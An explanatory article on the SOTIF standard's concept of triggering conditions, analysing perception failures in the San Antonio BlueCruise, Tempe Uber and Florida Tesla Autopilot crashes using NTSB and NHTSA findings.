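# Perception triggering conditions behind documented automated driving crashes

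## How a car with nothing broken can fail to see a hazard

A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road, such as low sun or a worn lane line, that leads a driving system to behave dangerously even though no part of it has failed. The term comes from automotive safety engineering, and it applies to many of the best-documented crashes of partly and fully automated cars since 2016.

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, in a mode that steers, holds the speed and lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. It was going 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such crashes, says that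 the weather was clear and dry and that investigators found no mechanical defect from before the crash. It also says that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the Honda.

### The vocabulary of ISO 21448

Car makers already had a standard for faults in electronics and software, ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked as designed. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where that assumption is wrong. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by weaknesses in the function itself. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes SOTIF as safety when all the elements of a system work as intended. Adding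 backup parts, the classic remedy for faults, does little to fix these weaknesses. The software company itemis points out that a second camera of the same type only duplicates the weakness of the first.

ISO (2022) calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, which can take two forms. In an insufficiency of specification, a requirement is missing, incomplete or wrong. ISO's example is an unusual road sign that the system cannot handle because nobody included it in the specification. In a performance insufficiency, the requirement is there but the technology cannot meet it, perhaps because a sensor's range is too short or the computer is too slow. The two can be hard to tell apart. A radar with too little range for motorway speeds has a technical limit, but somebody also chose that radar for motorways.

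A triggering condition is the specific condition in a scenario that activates the insufficiency. ISO illustrates it with automatic emergency braking, a separate function that brakes when it predicts an imminent collision. On a highway, the function mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. ISO identifies the triggering condition as whatever circumstance led to the misidentification, rather than the sign itself, and the performance insufficiency as the function's poor recognition. Several conditions may have to occur together, and they can build up gradually. "A stopped car" is therefore seldom a complete description of a triggering condition, which may also include the darkness, the closing speed and the angle of the car.

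The triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element, such as the camera software, and that element produces a wrong output. That output, alone or together with errors from other elements, makes the whole vehicle behave hazardously, for example by not braking. Hazardous behaviour leads to harm only if the scenario contains something to hit and nobody regains control in time. In San Antonio, the hazardous behaviour was that the Ford did not brake at all. The stationary Honda was both part of the triggering condition and the object to hit. The Ford's driver was the last safeguard, but the NTSB concluded that the driver's attention was probably on the navigation display.

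ISO treats driver inattention separately from triggering conditions. Using a highway system on a city street is "direct" misuse, which can be a triggering condition because it may cause the car to miss a stop sign. Falling asleep while using a system that needs supervision is "indirect" misuse. It removes the person who would have caught the car's error but does not cause that error. Developers must still address such misuse where it is reasonably foreseeable, and a driver-monitoring camera that misses it has a functional insufficiency with its own triggering condition. A single crash can therefore require two separate triggering conditions and a distracted driver at the same time.

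The standard also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers call known hazardous scenarios "Area 2" and unknown ones "Area 3", labels that appear in the draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021). *What is SOTIF*, an explainer from the engineering-software company Ansys, says the priority is to discover the unknown hazardous scenarios. Once a hazardous scenario is known, the developer can improve the system, restrict where it works or hand control back to the driver, and must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

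"Known" means known to the developer at a given time. A scenario can be familiar to every driver and still be missing from the developer's analysis. It can also move to a different area after the car goes on sale, so the 2022 edition has a clause on monitoring for problems in use.

The developers of the earliest cars did not have this vocabulary. ISO published the first edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* in January 2019, after a fatal crash involving a Tesla under partial automation in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and the deaths in Tempe, Arizona, and Mountain View, California, in 2018. That edition was mainly for emergency braking and driver assistance, with a warning that higher levels of automation might need additional measures. Only the 2022 edition covers every level, and compliance is voluntary. It would be unfair to fault a developer in 2016 for not following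 a standard that did not exist, but we can still ask whether that developer had reason to expect a particular hazard.

### From sensor to decision

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light that reaches each pixel. The image shows an object's direction precisely and has the detail needed to recognise a lane line, a brake light or a person. A single camera does not measure distance, so software must infer it from an object's apparent size, its position on the road or its movement between images. Cameras also depend on the light they receive, so they work less well in darkness, glare and fog.

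Lidar measures the distance to a point by timing the return of a laser pulse. Many thousands of pulses make a three-dimensional picture of surfaces, day or night. Fog, heavy rain and dust scatter the beam. The Mach-E had no lidar and relied on a forward camera, one mid-range and four short-range radars, and a detailed map.

Radar sends out radio waves. The delay of the echo gives distance, and the change in its frequency gives closing speed. Radar works in the dark and works far better than a camera in fog, but conventional automotive radar measures direction and shape only coarsely.

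Software then turns these measurements into a decision. Detection finds that something is there, and classification assigns it a type, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. Tracking links detections over time to estimate the object's path and speed, and prediction extends that path a few seconds ahead. A planner then chooses what the car should do. Real systems may merge or reorder some of these steps. In the generic design that Conrad and Schildbach analyse, the planner receives a new list of objects every 50 milliseconds, with each object's class, position, velocity and heading, and predictions for the next six seconds. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car travels about 1.7 metres between lists and about 200 metres in six seconds.

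Conrad and Schildbach assume for their purposes that the object list is complete and the predictions are reliable. On a real road, either assumption can fail. No planner, however good, can steer around an object missing from its list. One missed frame may not matter, because the car can brake harder a moment later. But if the object stays missing for the whole approach, the car never brakes for it.

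Stationary objects are particularly difficult for radar. An echo from an approaching object comes back at a higher frequency, shifted by 2*vf*/*c*, where *v* is the closing speed, *f* the radar's frequency and *c* the speed of light. At 74.7 mph, or 33.4 metres a second, a typical 77-gigahertz car radar gets a shift of about 17 kilohertz from a stopped car straight ahead. It gets the same shift from a bridge pier or an overhead sign, because the car is closing on them at the same speed. A car ahead moving at 65 mph produces a shift of only about 2 kilohertz, which makes it easy to distinguish from stationary objects.

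Radar could distinguish a bridge from a stationary car by the vertical angle of the echo, but it measures that angle poorly. An overpass five metres up is less than two degrees above the horizontal from 150 metres away, and at the speed in the San Antonio case the approaching car covers that distance in four and a half seconds. If it braked for every strong stationary echo, it would brake for many bridges.

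Designers discount radar returns from stationary objects. According to the NTSB, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle above 65 mph, even when the sensors have detected it. This rule applies only to vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving, so it excludes a car that brakes to a halt in view. Ford told investigators that it feared false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and the effect of sudden needless braking on the traffic behind. Emergency braking on the same car has no such cut-off for vehicles, but it needs high confidence from radar and camera combined. The NTSB notes that manufacturers may delay or refuse emergency braking when radar alone detects a stationary object. Making any of these thresholds stricter reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more real hazards.

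### What each level of automation expects of a human

How much a missed object matters depends on who is supposed to be watching the road. SAE International, an engineering body, defines the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, gives this scale legal force in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes.

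At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the human remains "fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". Ford's BlueCruise, Tesla's Autopilot and the system Tesla sells to private owners as Full Self-Driving are all Level 2. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task. At Level 3, the human must still be ready to take over if the system prompts them. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the people inside are passengers as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer designed it for. NHTSA also counts a prototype as an automated driving system if it is intended to become one, even with a safety operator at the wheel.

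An operational design domain can be quite specific. Conrad and Schildbach's example covers German motorways at up to 130 km/h, in temperatures from −20 to +50 °C and winds below force 8, with no pedestrians or bicycles. Each of these conditions is also an assumption about the world that can turn out to be false, as when a person walks onto the motorway.

Under SAE's definition of Level 2, there will be events the system can neither recognise nor respond to, and the driver is expected to handle them. Drivers do this poorly in practice, because the system does most of the driving most of the time and supervising it is dull. The NTSB found that drivers had relied too much on automation in crashes at Culver City, Mountain View and Delray Beach, and later in San Antonio. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no driver to step in, so safety in these events depends entirely on the developer's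 own analysis.

### Four questions and the evidence for answering them

To read a crash in these terms, one has to establish four things:

1. What was the condition, as narrowly as the evidence allows?
2. Which insufficiency did it activate, and was it one of specification or of performance?
3. What did the developer know beforehand, or have reason to expect?
4. What did the developer's analysis or design do with that knowledge?

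A condition counts as foreseeable if evidence available before the crash gave the developer reason to expect the car to encounter it in use. Such evidence includes earlier crashes and public lists of triggering conditions.

These questions differ from the NTSB's task of determining a probable cause. In San Antonio, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond to the stopped Honda, and it listed the inability of Ford's system to detect and respond to the car as a contributing factor. Finding the triggering condition would help explain that contributing factor, but it would not clear the driver of responsibility.

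Four kinds of records help show what condition triggered a crash and what the developer knew about it. NTSB reports are the most detailed, since investigators reconstruct the crash, download the car's data and question the manufacturer. NHTSA's defect files often cover many similar crashes at once, and they matter because NHTSA can compel a recall. Recall filings give the manufacturer's own description of what was wrong. The crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 are far more numerous but much less detailed. Recorded data can often establish what the condition was, but it is harder to find out what the developer knew, because that information tends to be in internal documents that outsiders see only after an investigation, a recall or a lawsuit.

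Even the San Antonio record is incomplete, because the module that should have stored BlueCruise data and forward camera images did not capture the crash. Investigators could not determine why.

The order in force since June 2025 requires a company to report a crash within five days of learning of it if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the reporting duties also cover tow-aways and lesser damage. A company may ask NHTSA to keep only three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. These are the fields that would help most with the questions above. A reader would look in the narrative for the triggering condition.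 The version identifies the software that had the insufficiency, and the design-domain field shows whether the developer meant the car to cope with that road.

Tesla withholds all three on virtually all of its Level 2 reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an investigation by the motoring news site Electrek, last updated in October 2026. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no narratives. Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla's practice, but anyone can check the redactions in NHTSA's public files, and the site concedes that Tesla's large number of crashes may reflect the large distances its cars cover with the system on. Tesla says disclosure would cause it financial harm. It has since released the narratives for all 17 of its reported robotaxi crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17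 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, so the secrecy now concerns its Level 2 cars.

The visible part of a Level 2 report gives roughly the place, time, road type, vehicle and speed before the crash. Electrek's reporters match these details to local news. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Vineland, New Jersey, on 22 August 2026. A Tesla Model Y left the southbound side of Route 55, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and struck an oncoming SUV, whose driver died. The police reported that the Tesla's driver had lost control. Tesla's report to NHTSA lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

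NHTSA counts a system as "engaged" if it was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, or even if an attempt to switch it on failed, so the label alone does not prove that the software was steering when the car left its lane. Even if it was, the public record does not show whether a lane marking, the light or something else triggered the error. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added to the list of such crashes in November. These cases show that fatal crashes with the system reported as engaged continue, but they cannot be sorted by triggering condition. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, count as confidential.

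The totals, like the individual reports, need to be used with caution. The NTSB counted 2,439 Tesla reports from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of all Level 2 reports, against 35 from Ford. Much of that gap probably reflects how companies find out about crashes. Data transmitted by Tesla's cars was the source for 83% of its reports, whereas Ford's data programmes did not even transmit whether an airbag had gone off. A company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it, so a manufacturer that collects less data has less to report. Reports can also be late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, opened an inquiry into numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum.

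## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian pushing a bicycle outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving car division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had fitted the car, a prototype, with an automated driving system, which was driving at the time. A test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

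Unlike the Ford in San Antonio, the prototype kept a full record of the crash, including each label the software gave Herzberg and each path it predicted for her. NTSB investigators used these data for the agency's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*. They found no mechanical defect, and the driving system logged no sensor or system failure during the trip.

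### From first detection to impact

The SUV was heading north at about 44 mph in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was crossing from a wide median on the left, at a place with no crosswalk. The car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and cameras. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). The timings below come from the NTSB.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | System's decision |
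|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No response |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static, outside the SUV's path | No response |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static, outside the SUV's path | No response |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | No response |
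| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static, outside the SUV's path | No response |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path | Plans to steer around it, to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer possible; suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
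| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Vasquez takes the wheel and the system disengages |

Before the 1.2-second mark, the car had slowed slightly for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. The plan to steer right would have taken the car in the direction she was walking. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### How the software lost her path

Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and from a goal that depended on its label. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk because, according to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

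Despite that gap, the software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, as long as it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian. It never labelled Herzberg as one. Each time it switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually predicted that she was standing still when it gave her a new label. When it kept a label a little longer, it predicted that she was travelling north along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist there would.

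The software also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as static and disregarded them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. Uber's design left less room around these objects, although a cautious design would leave more because nobody can say where they are going.

The cause of the Tempe crash would have been hard to determine from the outside. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis* (2024) lists a missed detection, a wrong prediction, an over-aggressive decision and a faulty control command as possible causes of the collision. The logs rule out a missed detection and point to the discarded tracking history. A tracking failure also played a part in the 2023 San Francisco crash, in which a Cruise robotaxi acted as if "forgetting" a pedestrian, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

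### Time and distance

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking, or *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. At 43 mph, the speed *v* is 19.2 metres a second. If the delay *t* is half a second and the deceleration *a* is 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber's software allowed, the car covers 9.6 metres before braking and 26.4 metres while braking. The total of 36 metres equals 1.9 seconds of travel at the original speed. The radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres.

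Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate it takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, which lengthens the stopping distance to about 49 metres, or 2.5 seconds of travel. The car could still have stopped if the software had predicted the collision soon enough.

A very simple method, which assumes that a moving object will keep its speed and direction, would have predicted Herzberg's path. The NTSB's measurements allow a rough check. At first detection, Herzberg was about 3 metres from the kerb of the median. She was just entering the left through lane 1.7 seconds later, at 3.9 seconds before impact. The edge of that lane was about 6 metres from the kerb, so she had walked at a brisk pace of about 1.8 metres a second.

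The lanes were 4.1 metres wide. At that pace she would reach the SUV's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software recorded her as partly in it. The projection puts her about 60 centimetres to the right of the lane's centre at impact, and the damage to the SUV was also slightly right of centre. The starting position is approximate, but moving it half a metre either way still leaves her in the SUV's lane at impact.

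A constant-velocity prediction from a retained track would have shown the danger 3.9 seconds before impact, when the SUV was 74 metres away. Even with the half-second delay and the jerk limit, stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 3.5 m/s², half the maximum Uber permitted, so the situation would never have met Uber's definition of an emergency.

It is less certain that Uber's own software would have used a retained track this way. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it had a little tracking history and still predicted travel along the lane. The assumed goal may have outweighed the observed movement. If so, keeping the history would have helped only if Uber had also changed the assumed goals.

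### Suppressed braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it held back its braking for a second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The same concern has shaped other developers' designs. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

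The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but the car gave no alert when suppression began. It alerted the operator a second later, 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg. By then the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, and in that case the software was designed to slow the car gradually rather than use the permitted braking just to make the collision less severe.

These rules made the impact worse, but dropping the one-second pause without also relaxing the jerk limit may not have made a large difference. The SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that instant would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. With the jerk limit, the brakes would hardly have reached full strength in time, and the SUV would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

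The XC90 also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misinterpret each other's signals, and that the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its warning and braking system would have alerted the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The SUV would also have been traveling slightly faster than 43 mph, the system's stated limit for pedestrians, when braking began.

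However, a physical test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom supports the result. Thatcham drove the same Volvo model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least reduced its severity. It also found that Uber's emergency braking was in some respects worse than the Volvo system it had replaced.

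### Specification or performance

Narrowly defined, the triggering condition was a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across several lanes, away from any crosswalk. The bicycle probably contributed to the system's changing classifications, although the NTSB does not explain why they kept changing. Because there was no crosswalk, the system would not have assigned the pedestrian a goal of crossing the road even if it had classified the person correctly.

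The unstable labelling was a performance insufficiency, because Uber had specified a pedestrian class and the software failed to apply it to the pedestrian. The NTSB considered object identification a challenge for any automated driving system and expected a prototype to make such mistakes.

Most of the other causes lay in the software's specification. By design, the software discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed, treated unknown objects as static and gave pedestrians no crossing goal away from a crosswalk. These rules made a common labelling error fatal. No developer can guarantee perfect labels, but retaining the earlier positions takes only modest engineering work, and Uber had made that change by the time it resumed testing nine months later.

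Action suppression is harder to classify. Uber added it to compensate for a system prone to false alarms, so a performance insufficiency led to it. But the rule itself was a design choice, and a poor one, because it relied on the operator without alerting her. The fault was in the planner. Conrad and Schildbach note that ISO 21448 has an additional list of methods for analysing planners, and their own analysis of one includes a check of boundary values. For Uber's planner, such a check would have covered situations that called for braking at slightly more than 7 m/s², in which the car waited a second and then barely braked.

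*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on applying the standard to AI-based driving, points out that an insufficiency can also lie in the vehicle as a whole. Switching off Volvo's braking fits that description, because Uber removed a working safety function and did not require its own system to match it.

### Darkness and rarity as explanations

Radar and lidar, which work in the dark, detected Herzberg 5.6 and 5.2 seconds before impact. On the dashcam video, she becomes visible only about two seconds before the collision. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that Vasquez told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere", which the video seems to support. Uber had chosen to test in all lighting conditions, so night was inside the operational design domain.

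The video is unreliable evidence of what a person could have seen. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than on the recording. Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed whether Uber was criminally liable, wrote that the video "likely does not accurately depict the events". In a police test under the same street lighting, an officer driving the crashed SUV could see a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 194 metres. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so 194 metres is a generous estimate for a driver at 45 mph.

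The best evidence that darkness was not the triggering condition comes from a simulation in which Uber's engineers ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The NTSB reports that this version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The engineers knew about the crash when they wrote the new software, so the simulation is weak evidence of how well it would handle other pedestrians. But it does show that the sensor data collected that night were good enough for software to detect her in time to brake.

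Darkness may have contributed to the unstable labels. The driving system's forward camera shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds before the crash, so it may have added little to the classification until then. Darkness would then be part of the triggering condition, but it would not explain why the software discarded the positions that radar and lidar had measured.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and security, cites the Tempe crash among its reasons for testing that focuses on rare events and recovery. The crash was unusual in some ways. Herzberg was crossing in front of an approaching car at night, and the NTSB found enough methamphetamine in her blood to suggest impaired judgment. The stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in ten years. Pedestrians pushing bicycles are also less common than pedestrians without them.

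Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators practised for jaywalkers on a closed course with motorised dummies, and they told investigators that they also encountered real jaywalkers while testing. The NTSB's report describes these encounters as routine in one passage and occasional in another. The median had signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing, next to a brick path that looked like a walkway, and Uber's route maps included signs. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg said in a statement that, nationally, over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections and nearly 75% occur in the dark.

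Uber could therefore reasonably have foreseen the condition, and its training course for operators shows that it did. The course prepared operators for pedestrians whom Uber's engineers had left out of the software's goals. Acting on what the company already knew would have done more good than more testing on rare events.

### Uber's reliance on the test driver

The NTSB traced that failure to ATG's safety management. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager working solely on the risks of road testing. The head of operations managed those risks in addition to another job and had no experience in safety management. ATG also lacked a comprehensive policy on vigilance and fatigue, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

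Because its own emergency braking was restricted and Volvo's was switched off, ATG depended on the operator. It had started with two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it cut this to one person, after installing a tablet that made logging easier. Uber said the change let it put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators.

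Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. While the SUV was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about a second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start responding. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

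Uber had evidence from its own fleet that it could not count on its operators to pay attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators on in-car video breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Yet supervisors seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's. Arizona required no safety plan from companies testing with an operator on board. The trade magazine ISHN reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

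### Later changes and the court cases

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. By then it had changed every rule discussed above. The software kept an object's history when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere. Uber had removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's braking system stayed on, because Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and the two companies had agreed which system took priority. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one at the wheel looked away for several seconds.

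Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed action suppression. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the cars were going no faster than 25 mph and had changed in many other ways. In August 2020 the company promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). That December it agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

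Uber faced no criminal charges. In March 2019, Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a letter that does not explain the finding. *What's my role* (2024), an analysis of who was responsible for the crash, reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court without admitting liability.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the television show was playing on a different phone, LAist reports. They also argued that Uber was partly to blame because it had put her in the car alone. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court can reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour if she completes the probation.

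## Florida, 2016 and 2019: lorries crossing in front of Tesla Autopilot

Two Tesla drivers died in Florida, in May 2016 and March 2019, when their cars each drove under the side of a lorry crossing the road. Both were using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, which follows the vehicle ahead at a set distance and steers to stay in the lane. In the 2016 crash, near Williston, the car's data contain no sign that it ever detected the lorry, whereas Uber's prototype in Tempe had detected the person it hit.

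### Two crashes with the same geometry

At Williston, a Model S was heading east on US-27A, a four-lane divided highway, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its lanes. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof (NTSB, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017). In Delray Beach, a Model 3 was heading south on US-441 when a lorry pulled out of a farm driveway on its right. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the lorry slowed at a stop sign but did not stop. This car also went under the trailer and lost its roof.

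| | Williston, 7 May 2016 | Delray Beach, 1 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Time and light | 4:36 pm, clear, sun high and behind the car | 6:17 am, nearly half an hour before sunrise |
| Car's speed | 74 mph | 69 mph |
| Lorry's movement | Left turn from the oncoming side | Crossing from the right at about 11 mph |
| Time available | At least 7 seconds | About 3 seconds with the lorry in the car's path (estimate) |
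| Autopilot steering switched on | 6.2 minutes before impact | About 10 seconds before impact |
| Hands detected on the wheel | 25 seconds in 37 minutes of use | None in the last 8 seconds |
| Evasive action by the driver | None | None |

An attentive driver at Williston would have had plenty of time to stop. The NTSB calculated a clear view of 345 metres, or up to 10.4 seconds at the car's speed. NHTSA's more cautious figure was seven seconds, in which the car would have travelled 232 metres. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped in about 128 metres.

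The Delray Beach crash left much less time to brake. If that lorry was about as long as the one at Williston and kept to 11 mph, its front crossed the car's path 2.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 87 metres away. With a half-second delay and the same braking, a car needs 83 metres to stop from 69 mph. An emergency braking system would have had to recognise the lorry almost at once to avoid the crash, although later braking would still have reduced the impact speed. A driver watching the road could also have seen the lorry rolling towards the stop sign.

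Neither car slowed for the lorry. At Williston, the collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on but did not activate. At Delray Beach, the car hit the lorry at about 68 mph, according to preliminary NTSB data reported by Levin (2019). Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash* adds that the driver had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with inattention by a car driver who relied too much on the automation.

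### Why the side of a trailer is hard to detect

NHTSA investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), explains how the design left the car unprepared for crossing traffic. The camera used a chip from the supplier Mobileye that classified vehicles with the help of a large set of images showing them from behind. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that set.

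The radar had a different weakness, because it was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. A lorry crossing at right angles has almost no speed along the car's path, so its echo resembles the echoes from stationary objects that designers discount. When the Delray Beach car was 87 metres away, the lorry's own movement added less than 1 metre a second to a closing speed of about 31 metres a second. Robohub reports that early car radars discarded cross traffic along with stalled cars for this reason. Tesla's emergency braking required the camera and radar to agree, so a miss by either would prevent it.

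Those are facts about the design. Nobody has established what the sensors registered at Williston, and the more specific explanations are conjecture.

Tesla first said, as quoted by The Robot Report, that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". This is plausible, since the sun was behind the car and lit the side of the trailer facing the car. The blog post *Man dies while driven by Tesla Autopilot* adds that the camera recorded only red and grey intensity, which would have made a white trailer harder to pick out. But the images investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event, so nobody can check the contrast. The Delray Beach crash happened before sunrise, so the triggering condition does not require a bright sky.

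Another theory concerns the open space under the trailer. Fortune (2016) reported that the motoring journalist Jason Torchinsky argued that a radar in the car's nose might have a blind spot above the bonnet. A Model S in Utah had already driven itself into the overhanging end of a trailer at low speed. At Williston, a lamp hanging below the trailer's side rail scraped the rear edge of the bonnet, about 90 centimetres above the ground, which confirms the clearance under the trailer.

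However, a blind spot is a more convincing explanation at parking distances than on a highway. If the radar is mounted half a metre above the road, the bottom of such a trailer is less than one degree above it from 50 metres away. A radar beam is normally several degrees tall, so part of the beam would have hit the trailer.

Soon after the crash became public, Tesla told Electrek that the high white side and a radar signature resembling an overhead sign had kept the brakes from firing, suggesting that the radar had picked up the trailer. Four weeks later it was less certain. *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016), citing an unnamed person familiar with a private briefing, reports that Tesla gave US Senate staff two theories. Either both sensors missed the trailer, or the camera missed it and the computer dismissed the radar signal as false. The car's log contains no detection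 of the lorry, as either a moving or a stationary object. That fits the first theory, and also the second if the software discarded the radar signal before logging it.

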